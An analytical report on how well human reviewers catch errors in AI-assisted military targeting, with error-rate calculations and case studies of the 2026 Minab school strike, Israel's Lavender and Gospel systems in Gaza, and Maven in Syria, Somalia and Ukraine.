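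Other experiments find that people are about as likely to follow advice from a machine as from a person. The West Point cadets switched after 6.5 percent of AI advice and 6.1 percent of human advice. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, and then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. About 49 percent of those with a robot adviser and about 48 percent of those with a human one changed their answer on the adviser's recommendation. When the adviser then recommended the opposite, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer did so again. The dilemma had no correct answer, so the experiment did not test whether the cadets could catch errors, but it suggests that some of what people call automation bias is a general readiness to take advice. If so, an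 analyst who passes on a machine's label as a personal judgement may influence a commander just as much as the machine would.

*Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* reports a result closer to the Israeli one. Its 57 computer science students tended to disagree with advice about cyber threats when it came from an AI. Unlike the cadets, they assessed written recommendations and had no picture that could show whether the advice was right. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at US war colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions, but did not test how well they would find its mistakes.

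Two wartime cases show the harm each kind of failure can do. In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. That account may be too simple. In the usual summary of the Navy's investigation, the system had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported a descending one with a military code. On that version, the crew misread or misreported correct data, which is not quite the same as rejecting a machine's recommendation. Either way, trusting the system's data more would probably have saved the passengers.

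During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe. They describe a chain of human and machine errors that began with a mistake by the automated aid and got worse because units routinely left the system on its automated settings. The crews' psychology was therefore only part of the problem. Their organisation had made deferring to the machine the normal procedure, which testing individual soldiers for automation bias would not have revealed.

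The air-defence crews in the Flight 655 and Patriot cases had very little time, whereas a target vetted weeks in advance allows for more checking. Reviewers need to be able to tell which outputs are wrong, because the two cases make it hard to recommend more trust or more doubt in general. Always believing the computer might have saved Flight 655, but something close to that is what went wrong with the Patriots.

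### How many errors get through

Reviewers can therefore make two kinds of mistake, and both affect what a commander ends up approving. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 (10 percent) are wrong. Reviewers reject half of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the correct ones:

- They reject 50 wrong nominations and approve 50.
- They reject 45 correct nominations and approve 855.
- Of the 905 approved targets, 50 are wrong, or about 5.5 percent.

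If a share *e* of nominations is wrong, and reviewers reject a share *c* of the wrong ones and *f* of the correct ones, the share of approved targets that are wrong is e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]. The table shows how this share changes.

| Nominations that are wrong | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 5.5% |
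| 10% | 90% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 40% | 50% | 5% | 26% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |

A 50 percent catch rate is a guess, but it may not be pessimistic. The very experienced radiologists rated 45.5 percent of mammograms correctly when the machine's suggestion was wrong. To cut the share of wrong targets from 10 percent to 1 percent while rejecting 5 percent of the correct ones, reviewers would have to catch about 91 percent of the errors.

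If reviewers simply distrust the machine and reject half of its targets regardless of merit, the force carries out half as many wrong strikes, but each approved target is as likely to be wrong as it was before review. This might still be worthwhile if the force can do without the rejected targets.

The system's accuracy matters at least as much as the quality of the review. Maven scored 60 percent in the 2024 tests. If that score applied to nominations, about 40 percent of them would be wrong, and if reviewers caught half of those errors, about a quarter of the approved targets would still be wrong.

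A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first missed. A second reviewer with the same rates as the first and independent judgement would cut the share of approved targets that are wrong from 5.5 to 3.0 percent. If the second reviewer misses every error the first missed, perhaps because both see the same misleading picture, and rejects another 5 percent of the correct targets, the share rises to 5.8 percent.

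In the original example, 45 of the 95 rejected nominations are real targets. A commander who checked the rejects would find that reviewers were wrong in almost half their objections, and might press them to object less. But the reviews would still be valuable, because they would have prevented 50 wrong strikes. Reviewers can also reconsider a launcher they rejected, but they can't undo a strike on a civilian truck.

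### What carries over to a targeting cell

In the experiments, cadets resisted most wrong advice when they could check it, and Israeli personnel were warier of a system than of human officers. These results don't support, as a general rule, the claim critics sometimes make that people in a targeting cell will approve whatever the machine proposes. However, none of these people had spent a week approving hundreds of nominations from a system that kept being right. The artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept" was in a situation more like that of the radiologists, who received wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones. According to a 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people wrongly accept automation's output more often when its accuracy is always high than when its accuracy varies.

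Defenders of human review have good evidence that people with relevant skill and something to check against will catch some errors. They have much weaker evidence that military training makes officers dependable reviewers. The cadets' advantage has several possible explanations, and the task was to recognise an aircraft from the shape of its wings and tail, not to trace an intercept or notice that the record of a building was out of date.

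No public experiment seems to have measured how many errors serving imagery analysts catch in a realistic queue of nominations. In such a test, analysts would need to use their own software under their normal workload, and the errors would need to be as rare and as plausible as real ones. The test could be fairly small. With 50 planted errors, a catch rate of around one half would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so a force could still tell whether its reviewers were closer to the very experienced radiologists or to the 91 percent in the example.

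## What went wrong in the strike on the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and US targeting records still classified it as a Guard facility. The target went through several stages of human review before the strike, and no public account mentions a reviewer who objected.

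The best account of those stages is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation. It relies mainly on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry, who spoke anonymously and said they were limited in what they could share. The Pentagon had not released its own report when the article was published, and does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

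### How many people died?

The missiles struck on a Saturday morning, which is a school day in Iran. YAC News, an activist outlet, reports in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) that UN investigators found the first missile hit the lower floor and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved in the short interval between them.

Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156 in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists the dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Many reports call the school a girls' school, but 73 of the 120 pupils killed were boys.

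Other counts are higher. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, according to an Associated Press story in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, while Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gave at least 175. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) reported 168 students and 14 teachers killed, but 168 may be the total death toll. The prosecutor's figure seems the most useful because it includes details of who the dead were, though it comes from a government at war with the United States.

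### What the investigations found

Within two weeks of the strike, several news organisations had reported that a preliminary US inquiry pointed to old data. Officers at US Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report quoted by FlowingData. Reuters (2026) and a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave similar explanations on 11 March. The anonymous sources may all have been describing the same preliminary review, so the agreement between the reports is weaker confirmation than separate inquiries would provide.

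A UN fact-finding mission published a report on 17 September. The Human Rights Council had created the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's repression of protesters, and the same report accuses Tehran of crimes against humanity. The investigators interviewed 73 people, examined satellite images, videos and munitions, and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. If that is right, the missiles worked as planned, the error lay in the choice of target, and the school was not accidentally caught in an attack on the neighbouring base.

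The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, published in The Straits Times, the mission said that failing to update the intelligence and confirm the target was more than negligence, and that the United States had acted "recklessly" despite knowing of a substantial risk. This seems to conflict with accounts from the Pentagon's inquiry that staff were confident the site was military. Both could be true if part of the US government knew about the school but the people approving the target did not.

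According to the same Reuters story, the mission also said the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Bloomberg's account doesn't mention a commander. The mission is not known to have used internal US files, so its findings are better evidence of what the missiles hit than of what US staff believed. If the United States did rely on such intelligence, though, somebody had received recent information about the site, and an old database entry would be only part of the explanation.

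The White House dismissed the findings, and its spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department did not consider the findings credible. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was responsible. In June he told reporters that "Mistakes are made" (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*), and in July he said he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. ARY News wrote in March that the Pentagon had accepted responsibility, but the Pentagon had not done so publicly.

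Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the full inquiry, which began in March. In July CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By the autumn officials were saying that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth still planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of an article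 in The Atlantic, said that officials still had not given the causes.

### A school in a military database

The changes at the site are the best-supported part of the account because anyone can check them in commercial satellite images. Builders added a barrier and a separate entrance for the school in 2016, according to ARY News. Bloomberg's analysis found that the walls and entrances separating the school from the base appeared complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch, play markings on the ground and rows for assembly. The school operated openly, and the UN mission found no evidence of military use.

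At least one US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, logged remarks about them in a digital tool that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The database continued to classify the building as military. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the building had been classified as a naval facility.

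The evidence for this warning is good but not conclusive. It comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and the other accounts seem to repeat Bloomberg's reporting. None of them quotes the remarks, and their wording matters. A remark that the building had a new wall and entrance would have been a reason to look again, while a remark that it was now a primary school should have been enough to remove it from any target list. It is also unclear who could read entries in the tool and whether anyone was responsible for copying corrections from it into the database.

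A link between the two systems might have solved the problem, but only if somebody acted on the remarks. The database could also have been corrected at other times, since the signs of a school had been visible from above for more than seven years. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian protection, said in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* that staff may have used data more than a decade old without verifying what was currently at the site. He no longer held that job, so his statement is an expert's interpretation of the reports rather than testimony about the strike.

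### The last days of February

Planners wanted the first strikes to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the naval division of the Revolutionary Guard was high on Central Command's list. Staff entered the Minab site into the Maven Smart System under its old classification, and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day.

According to the officials, the administration's demand for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise targets. The New Indian Express attributes part of the rush to the collapse of negotiations shortly before the war, after which staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. General Caine said the operation followed months or years of planning. These accounts could both be true if staff had kept a target list for years but made the final selection in a hurry. Staff are most likely to discover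 changes at an old target during the last check before a strike.

Bloomberg also reports that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. That work included assessing how well each target fitted the operation's aims, and a Guard naval facility would have fitted them very well. Staff could have spent hours on that assessment without discovering that the facility was a school. They needed time to check what the building was, and there is no public account of how much time anyone had for that or whether they used it.

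US doctrine recommends giving intelligence agencies a second chance to object to old targets, but no public account shows whether that happened before the Minab strike. Even a formal vetting request might not have caught the error, because the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps vet targets, had supplied the outdated data. If its staff had checked the site against that same data, they would have confirmed the mistake.

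### The civilian-harm review that did not happen

The Pentagon also had civilian harm mitigation teams, which the Biden administration had built up after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. They mapped the civilian surroundings of targets, assessed whether noncombatants were present and proposed less dangerous ways to strike. Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist who had worked on the programme, told ProPublica that the military was finally getting serious about the problem.

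People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that Hegseth had cut staff across several civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Officials involved in the inquiry said that no member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site because of the cuts and a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. These reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine in recent years.

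A rough estimate makes the first reason plausible. If a basic check took half an hour per target, which is a guess, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Ten people could do that in just over a working week, but one person would need about three months. The team could, however, have concentrated on targets in towns. The second reason would have kept even a full team from making these checks.

It is uncertain whether a review would have saved the school, and Bloomberg also leaves the question open. If the team had relied on the same database, it might have looked for civilians near the building without asking whether the building itself was civilian. But people mapping a neighbourhood have a reason to examine its walls, entrances and playgrounds, and nobody else in the process is known to have had that reason.

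### What staff expected Maven to do

According to the officials, some Central Command staff relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. Nobody has explained why they expected this, and the accounts don't show how many people did or whether any of them handled the Minab site. Overreliance on the AI is therefore a less well-supported explanation for the strike than the old classification.

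Palantir replied that nothing showed its software was at fault, and that it was not responsible for the data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users often understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Palantir's denial may therefore describe the contract correctly, but its staff, training or screens could still have given users the wrong idea about the software.

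This false expectation is dangerous because it makes the absence of a warning look like evidence that a record is current. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 target records are outdated. If the software flagged 80 percent of outdated records, only four would go unflagged, and a reviewer could reasonably check the unflagged records a little less closely. If the software doesn't check for outdated records, all 20 go unflagged. An unflagged record looks the same to the reviewer in both cases.

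After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for disqualifying facts and for inaccuracies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that the check that staff had imagined was at least partly feasible technically, although adding it later does not prove that Palantir had a duty to provide it earlier.

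One anonymous remark is weak evidence of how well the tool works. Nobody has said how many anomalies it found, how many it missed or how often it raised false alarms. Whether it would have caught the Minab error depends on what data it can read. With access to the 2019 remarks or dated images of the site, it might well have found the conflict. If it could read only the main database, it might have found a consistent record and passed it. Staff could also repeat the original mistake if they treat the new tool as the final check.

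### Four explanations

Accounts of the strike blame bad data, too little time, staffing cuts or too much reliance on software. These explanations are compatible, and officials described an accumulation of small decisions. But they don't all have the same weight, as becomes clearer if each is changed on its own. (The judgements in the table are estimates, and they assume that the old classification was the main reason for the strike.)

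| Suppose only this had been different | Would it have stopped the strike? |
|---|---|
| Someone had corrected the database after the 2019 remarks | Very probably, because staff would not have received the building as a Guard facility |
| Staff had two more weeks | Only if somebody used them to look at recent images of this site |
| A civilian-harm team of ten had taken part in planning | Quite possibly, if it looked at the building as well as its surroundings |
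| Staff had known that Maven did not look for old data | Only if they had then checked the record another way |

The old classification therefore best explains why the school became a target, and the other three help explain why it remained one. According to Military Times, former military officials similarly told Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame", pointing to stale data that people had curated and fed into Maven. They are probably right about the origin of the error, and no public account says that a detection model mistook the playground for a naval base. But blaming only the data overlooks the people who reportedly thought the software was checking it.

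### Would a careful person have caught it on the screen?

Whether a reviewer could have caught the error depends mostly on the date of the satellite image they saw. Maven's map can show satellite images, but no public account describes what it showed of Minab. If a reviewer had the military label beside an image from before 2016, the label would have matched the image, and a careful person would probably have approved the target. Bloomberg reported in October that outdated imagery contributed to the strike, so some staff may have been in this position.

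A careful reviewer with an image from 2018 or later would have had a fair chance of recognizing the school. The football pitch alone might not have raised doubts, since soldiers also play football, but a separate entrance, painted walls and play markings are harder to reconcile with a naval facility. To see them, the reviewer would have had to zoom in on a target that everyone else seemed sure about. According to The New Indian Express, Pentagon investigators found high confidence in the military classification throughout the process. The map would have marked the building as a no-strike site only if somebody had already listed it as a school.

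Someone looking only at the Maven screen would probably have missed the error, unless it showed a recent, detailed image. Someone who also opened a current commercial image and asked why the building had its own entrance could plausibly have caught the error in a few minutes.

Reviewers at different stages therefore bear different responsibility. A lawyer who received a file describing a Guard naval facility could have applied the rules correctly and still approved a strike on a school, because the record was wrong. An imagery specialist assigned to confirm what the building was would have failed as a reviewer if they had a recent picture and did not examine it. The public evidence doesn't establish whether such a specialist existed. If commanders never assigned anyone to compare the record with the site as it was in February 2026, the fault lies with them more than with any individual reviewer.

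Adding stages does little to solve this. The process has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. If each group had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing a wrong classification, the error would get past all six only 1.6 percent of the time. But if they all rely on the same database entry, none of them has much chance of noticing the error, however conscientious they are.

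In 2019, about seven years before the strike, the analyst compared the site with its record and noticed that something had changed. Human review worked to that extent, but it failed as meaningful review because the analyst's remarks changed nothing in the database that targeting staff used. The Pentagon's report could settle much of what remains uncertain if it included the text of those remarks, named the offices that could read them, and gave the date of the newest image that anyone opened before approving the target.

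## What do operations in Gaza, Syria, Somalia and Ukraine show?

The error at Minab began with an old record that people had entered. In Gaza, software itself reportedly nominated many of the people and buildings to be targeted, so the war there is the largest known case of people checking machine-generated targets under pressure. The evidence from Syria, Somalia and Ukraine is thinner, but each case concerns a different part of the checking process.

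### Gaza: buildings and people

Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had long kept a "target bank" of sites and people linked to Hamas and Hezbollah. Analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. This description comes from a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, which drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems, many of whom spoke anonymously.

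The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) helped fill the target bank faster. It proposes structures to strike, such as tunnels and rocket sites, using hundreds of algorithms that search intercepts, satellite images and social networks. One algorithm looked for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets. A former officer told the Post that these tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each proposal, and a senior officer adds the approved ones to the bank. On 2 November 2023 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said that the Gospel had helped them bomb 12,000 targets, which works out at about 460 a day since the war began.

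Lavender gives each person a score for how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Three people familiar with the system told the Post that the score could rise if someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changed phones and addresses often, or appeared in Hamas files. Analysts can't confirm from a photograph that someone belongs to Hamas, as they might confirm the presence of a physical object. Families who flee bombing also change address often, so their scores could rise for reasons unrelated to Hamas.

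### Twenty seconds

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call, made the system of that name public. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war, when the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. That figure counts people marked, not people attacked. Officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence. One of the six said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the target was male.

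The officers knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. According to Ynet, the intelligence unit got this figure by checking a random sample of Lavender's predictions. That is a sensible way to estimate precision, although the unit was assessing its own work. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were wrongly included.

But the 10 percent error rate would hold only at the score threshold the unit used when it drew the sample. Suppose the sample came from a list of 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 were wrongly marked. Commanders then lower the threshold to get more targets, which adds 27,000 people with weaker scores. If 20 percent of these are wrong, the full list contains 6,400 errors, or about 17 percent, but people still cite the 10 percent rate.

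Checking the target's sex would hardly have helped. The officer who described the 20-second check said, as quoted by Common Dreams, that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a suspect had passed his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man", all of whom would pass the check because they are male. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people and 100 are wrong, of whom 90 are men carrying someone else's phone and ten are women. Removing the ten women lowers the error rate only from 10 percent to 9.1 percent (90 of 990). To catch the other errors, the reviewer would have had to find out who was carrying the phone that day.

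### The denial and the later reporting

The IDF rejected this account in a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people forces could attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that its procedures require a separate assessment of expected harm to civilians. The IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

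Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) tries to reconcile the two accounts, which is partly possible. The IDF described its rules, while Abraham's sources described what officers did, and officers can break a rule or receive permission to ignore it. The IDF's denial about prediction is harder to reconcile, because three people described a likelihood score to the Post independently of the IDF's statement. One side is wrong unless the IDF meant something narrow by "system".

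In contrast to the 20-second figure, the Post also reported that vetting a recommendation from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. About 300 soldiers staffed the target operation around the clock early in the war. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources. The IDF cut this to one at the start of the war, according to two people familiar with the work. One soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and another source said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male.

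In May 2026, Kahn and colleagues cited this investigation in arguing that the account of reviewers having only seconds was "likely incorrect". They also argued that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Their first point goes too far, since the same investigation describes strikes in which reviewers checked nothing beyond the target's sex. More likely, practice varied between units and from week to week, and Abraham's source described the worst cases.

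Their second point is stronger, and the staffing figures support it. If 300 soldiers each worked eight hours, they supplied 2,400 hours a day. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 people would take 18,500 hours, or about eight days, and doing the same for the Gospel's 12,000 targets would take another two and a half days. Not all of the 300 were analysts, and they had other duties, but a force of that size could have given most targets far more than 20 seconds within the first month. So the shortest checks look more like a decision about pace and rules than a limit the software imposed.

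Commanders also decided how many bystanders a strike could kill. A former legal adviser to the IDF told the Post that in 2014 the accepted ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant. The Israeli group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimonies, said it rose in this war to about 15 civilians for a low-level militant. The IDF say they assess each strike individually and do not carry out strikes that would cause excessive harm.

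If the reported ratio is roughly right, mistaken identity may account for a small part of the civilian deaths. Suppose forces bomb 100 men at home whom Lavender has marked, ten of them wrongly, and each strike also kills five bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians, including the ten men. A perfect identity check would stop ten strikes and save 60 civilians, or 12 percent. The other 450 would still die in strikes on correctly marked men. Experts who spoke to +972 Magazine similarly attributed the scale of the killing to human decisions.

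Some of the Post's sources argue that automation contributed to the higher tolerance for civilian deaths by making large numbers of low-level militants easy to find. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the tools served speed more than accuracy, though it adds that outsiders cannot verify the reported claims without full access to the systems. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

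An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the Post. An internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language software missed slang. Hamas members often called a bomb "batikh", or watermelon, and the software could not tell these conversations from ones about fruit. A commander who knew that a finding relied on this software could have asked an Arabic speaker to listen to the call, though the unit had cut its Arabic specialists while hiring engineers.

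The IDF told the Post that the tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate. The fabric search plausibly helped, since few people could compare years of satellite photographs field by field. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argues that finding enemy capabilities faster makes a war shorter and less deadly. That may be true of some wars, but this one had lasted 14 months when the Post published his argument.

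Nearly all of this evidence concerns the first months of the war, and practice may have changed since. It is compatible with the 2026 experiments in which Israeli personnel trusted a decision-support system less than human officers, because those participants were free to refuse. An officer in October 2023 could have distrusted Lavender just as much and still had superiors' approval to accept its list.

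### Syria: a vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US sensors were pointed at the compound. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old man named Barakat was on his way home with two friends. He later told NPR that they had spent the day working at an olive press.

According to Shabibi, who draws on Katrina Manson's history of Maven, the system detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Barakat's two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

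If this account is right, the detector correctly reported a vehicle, but the detection did not help to establish whether the people inside were fighters. Suppose that one in ten vehicles on that road that night carried fighters. Even if a detection is 99 percent likely to be a vehicle, the chance that fighters were inside remains about one in ten. A commander may still have felt more certain that they were, because a box that appears on a screen during a raid seems like information about the enemy.

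The detection was also the kind of success that Maven's supporters want. If the vehicle had carried armed men towards the raid, spotting it might have saved American lives. But without Maven, the three men might have driven home unnoticed. Finding more vehicles gives a commander more decisions to make about strangers, in this case while troops were on the ground nearby.

The evidence has gaps. Barakat's account is a survivor's testimony, and Maven's role became public only in 2026. Shabibi treats the vehicle in Manson's book as Barakat's, which is probably right given the time and place, but he does not describe what the commander could see of its occupants. The unreleased review might show whether anyone tried to identify them.

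A later case shows how hard it can be to establish whether AI was involved at all. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify threats. One strike hit a parked car in Iraq and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

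When reporters asked about the software, a military spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes its technology chief had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Airwars, which has read hundreds of US civilian harm assessments, says they have not examined the technology used to choose targets. Al-Rawi may therefore have died because of a wrong detection, because of a correct detection but a poor check of the surroundings, or in a strike that did not involve Maven.

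### Somalia: before and after Maven

In December 2017, Maven reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia, where US forces were fighting the Islamist armed group al-Shabaab. A strike-cell analyst told The Intercept (2023) that people watching drone video in that war made checks he called "wickets". One was to confirm that no civilians were present. Maven's models added boxes to this kind of video.

Shabibi's November 2026 investigation for Airwars and The Intercept compares the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The last row of the table gives deaths per strike.

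| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for most of the increase in civilian deaths. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60, roughly 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 additional deaths come from a higher average toll per strike.

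There are too few strikes to be sure that the share of harmful ones changed. It went from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

A bigger problem is that the rules for strikes also changed. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm noncombatants. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and relied more on private contractors. Looser rules would probably lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike even without Maven.

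The timing also makes Maven a doubtful explanation. The special operators who first received its models in Somalia found them useless, so the software probably had little influence on the earliest strikes in the "after" period. Bot Mutiny also reports, from Manson's book, that the first models correctly detected less than 30 percent of objects in unfamiliar terrain, and at times less than 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the book does not seem to link them to it and engineers had trained the models on Somali drone footage. Maven could still have contributed later, as it improved, since finding more targets was one of its purposes.

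Airwars' counts depend on which reports it includes. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 from incidents with fair reporting or US confirmation, and 244 to 407 across all local allegations. US forces have confirmed five. The minimums in the November analysis add up to 104 deaths in four years, more than the minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so the analysis presumably includes some weaker reports. An article on Hiiraan Online objects that Airwars attributes some strikes to the United States based on general references to "international partners", when other forces were also active in Somalia. If weak reports were more common in one period than the other, they would skew the comparison between the two.

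Shabibi does not claim to have shown causation, which he writes is close to impossible to show while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The counts do fit his narrower finding that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. A better test would start in March 2017, so that the same rules applied before and after Maven's arrival, and would separate strikes that used Maven's detections from those that did not. Such a test is getting harder to run on recent strikes. DeCamp reported in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) that the United States carried out at least 104 strikes there between January and November 2026, but that its Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

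### Ukraine: vehicles near a front line

Ukraine's best-known battlefield systems are Delta, a shared digital map, and GisArta and Kropyva, which artillery units use. Kahn and colleagues describe all three as decision-support systems that combine sensor data, make it searchable for soldiers and offer recommendations. In a simple case, a drone crew reports a vehicle, a ground unit reports one nearby, and the software places both on the same map. Somebody has to decide whether they are two vehicles or one, a matching problem common to all fusion systems, and a commander has to decide whether to fire.

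A drone makes that check easier. If its crew can keep the vehicle in view, they can look again just before the guns fire and see afterwards what the shell hit. A crew that destroys a wooden decoy may recognise the next one. Reviewers whose targets are buildings in a distant city seldom learn of their mistakes so quickly.

The United States also gave Ukraine a "basic" version of Maven after the 2022 invasion to help it find Russian vehicles, people and buildings. Airwars reports mixed results and says snow, dense foliage and decoys can hinder the system. It gives no error rate for Ukraine, but says Maven's accuracy in changeable desert terrain was below 30 percent at its worst. The commander of the 18th Airborne Corps said the war "became our laboratory", which suggests the Americans learned from the failures.

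Even an imperfect detector can be useful near a front line. A large share of the vehicles there are military, so a larger share of its detections will be right than in a city at peace. Many of its errors also do less harm, since a shell that hits a decoy is wasted but kills nobody. The risk to civilians returns when forces use the same detector in a town where people still live.

### The same gap in each case

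In all of these operations, the software gave commanders only part of what they needed to know, and a person had to supply the rest.

| Case | What the software put forward | What a person still had to establish | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, Lavender | Someone whose data resembled a militant's | Whether he was one, and whether he still had the phone | Several insiders in two investigations, against an official denial |
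| Gaza, the Gospel | A structure with possible military use | Whether Hamas was using it, and who else was there | Insiders and official counts, with no error rate |
| Barisha | A vehicle | Who was inside | One survivor, one book and an unreleased review |
| Somalia | People and vehicles in drone video | Whether they belonged to al-Shabaab | Counts of harm that cannot isolate Maven |
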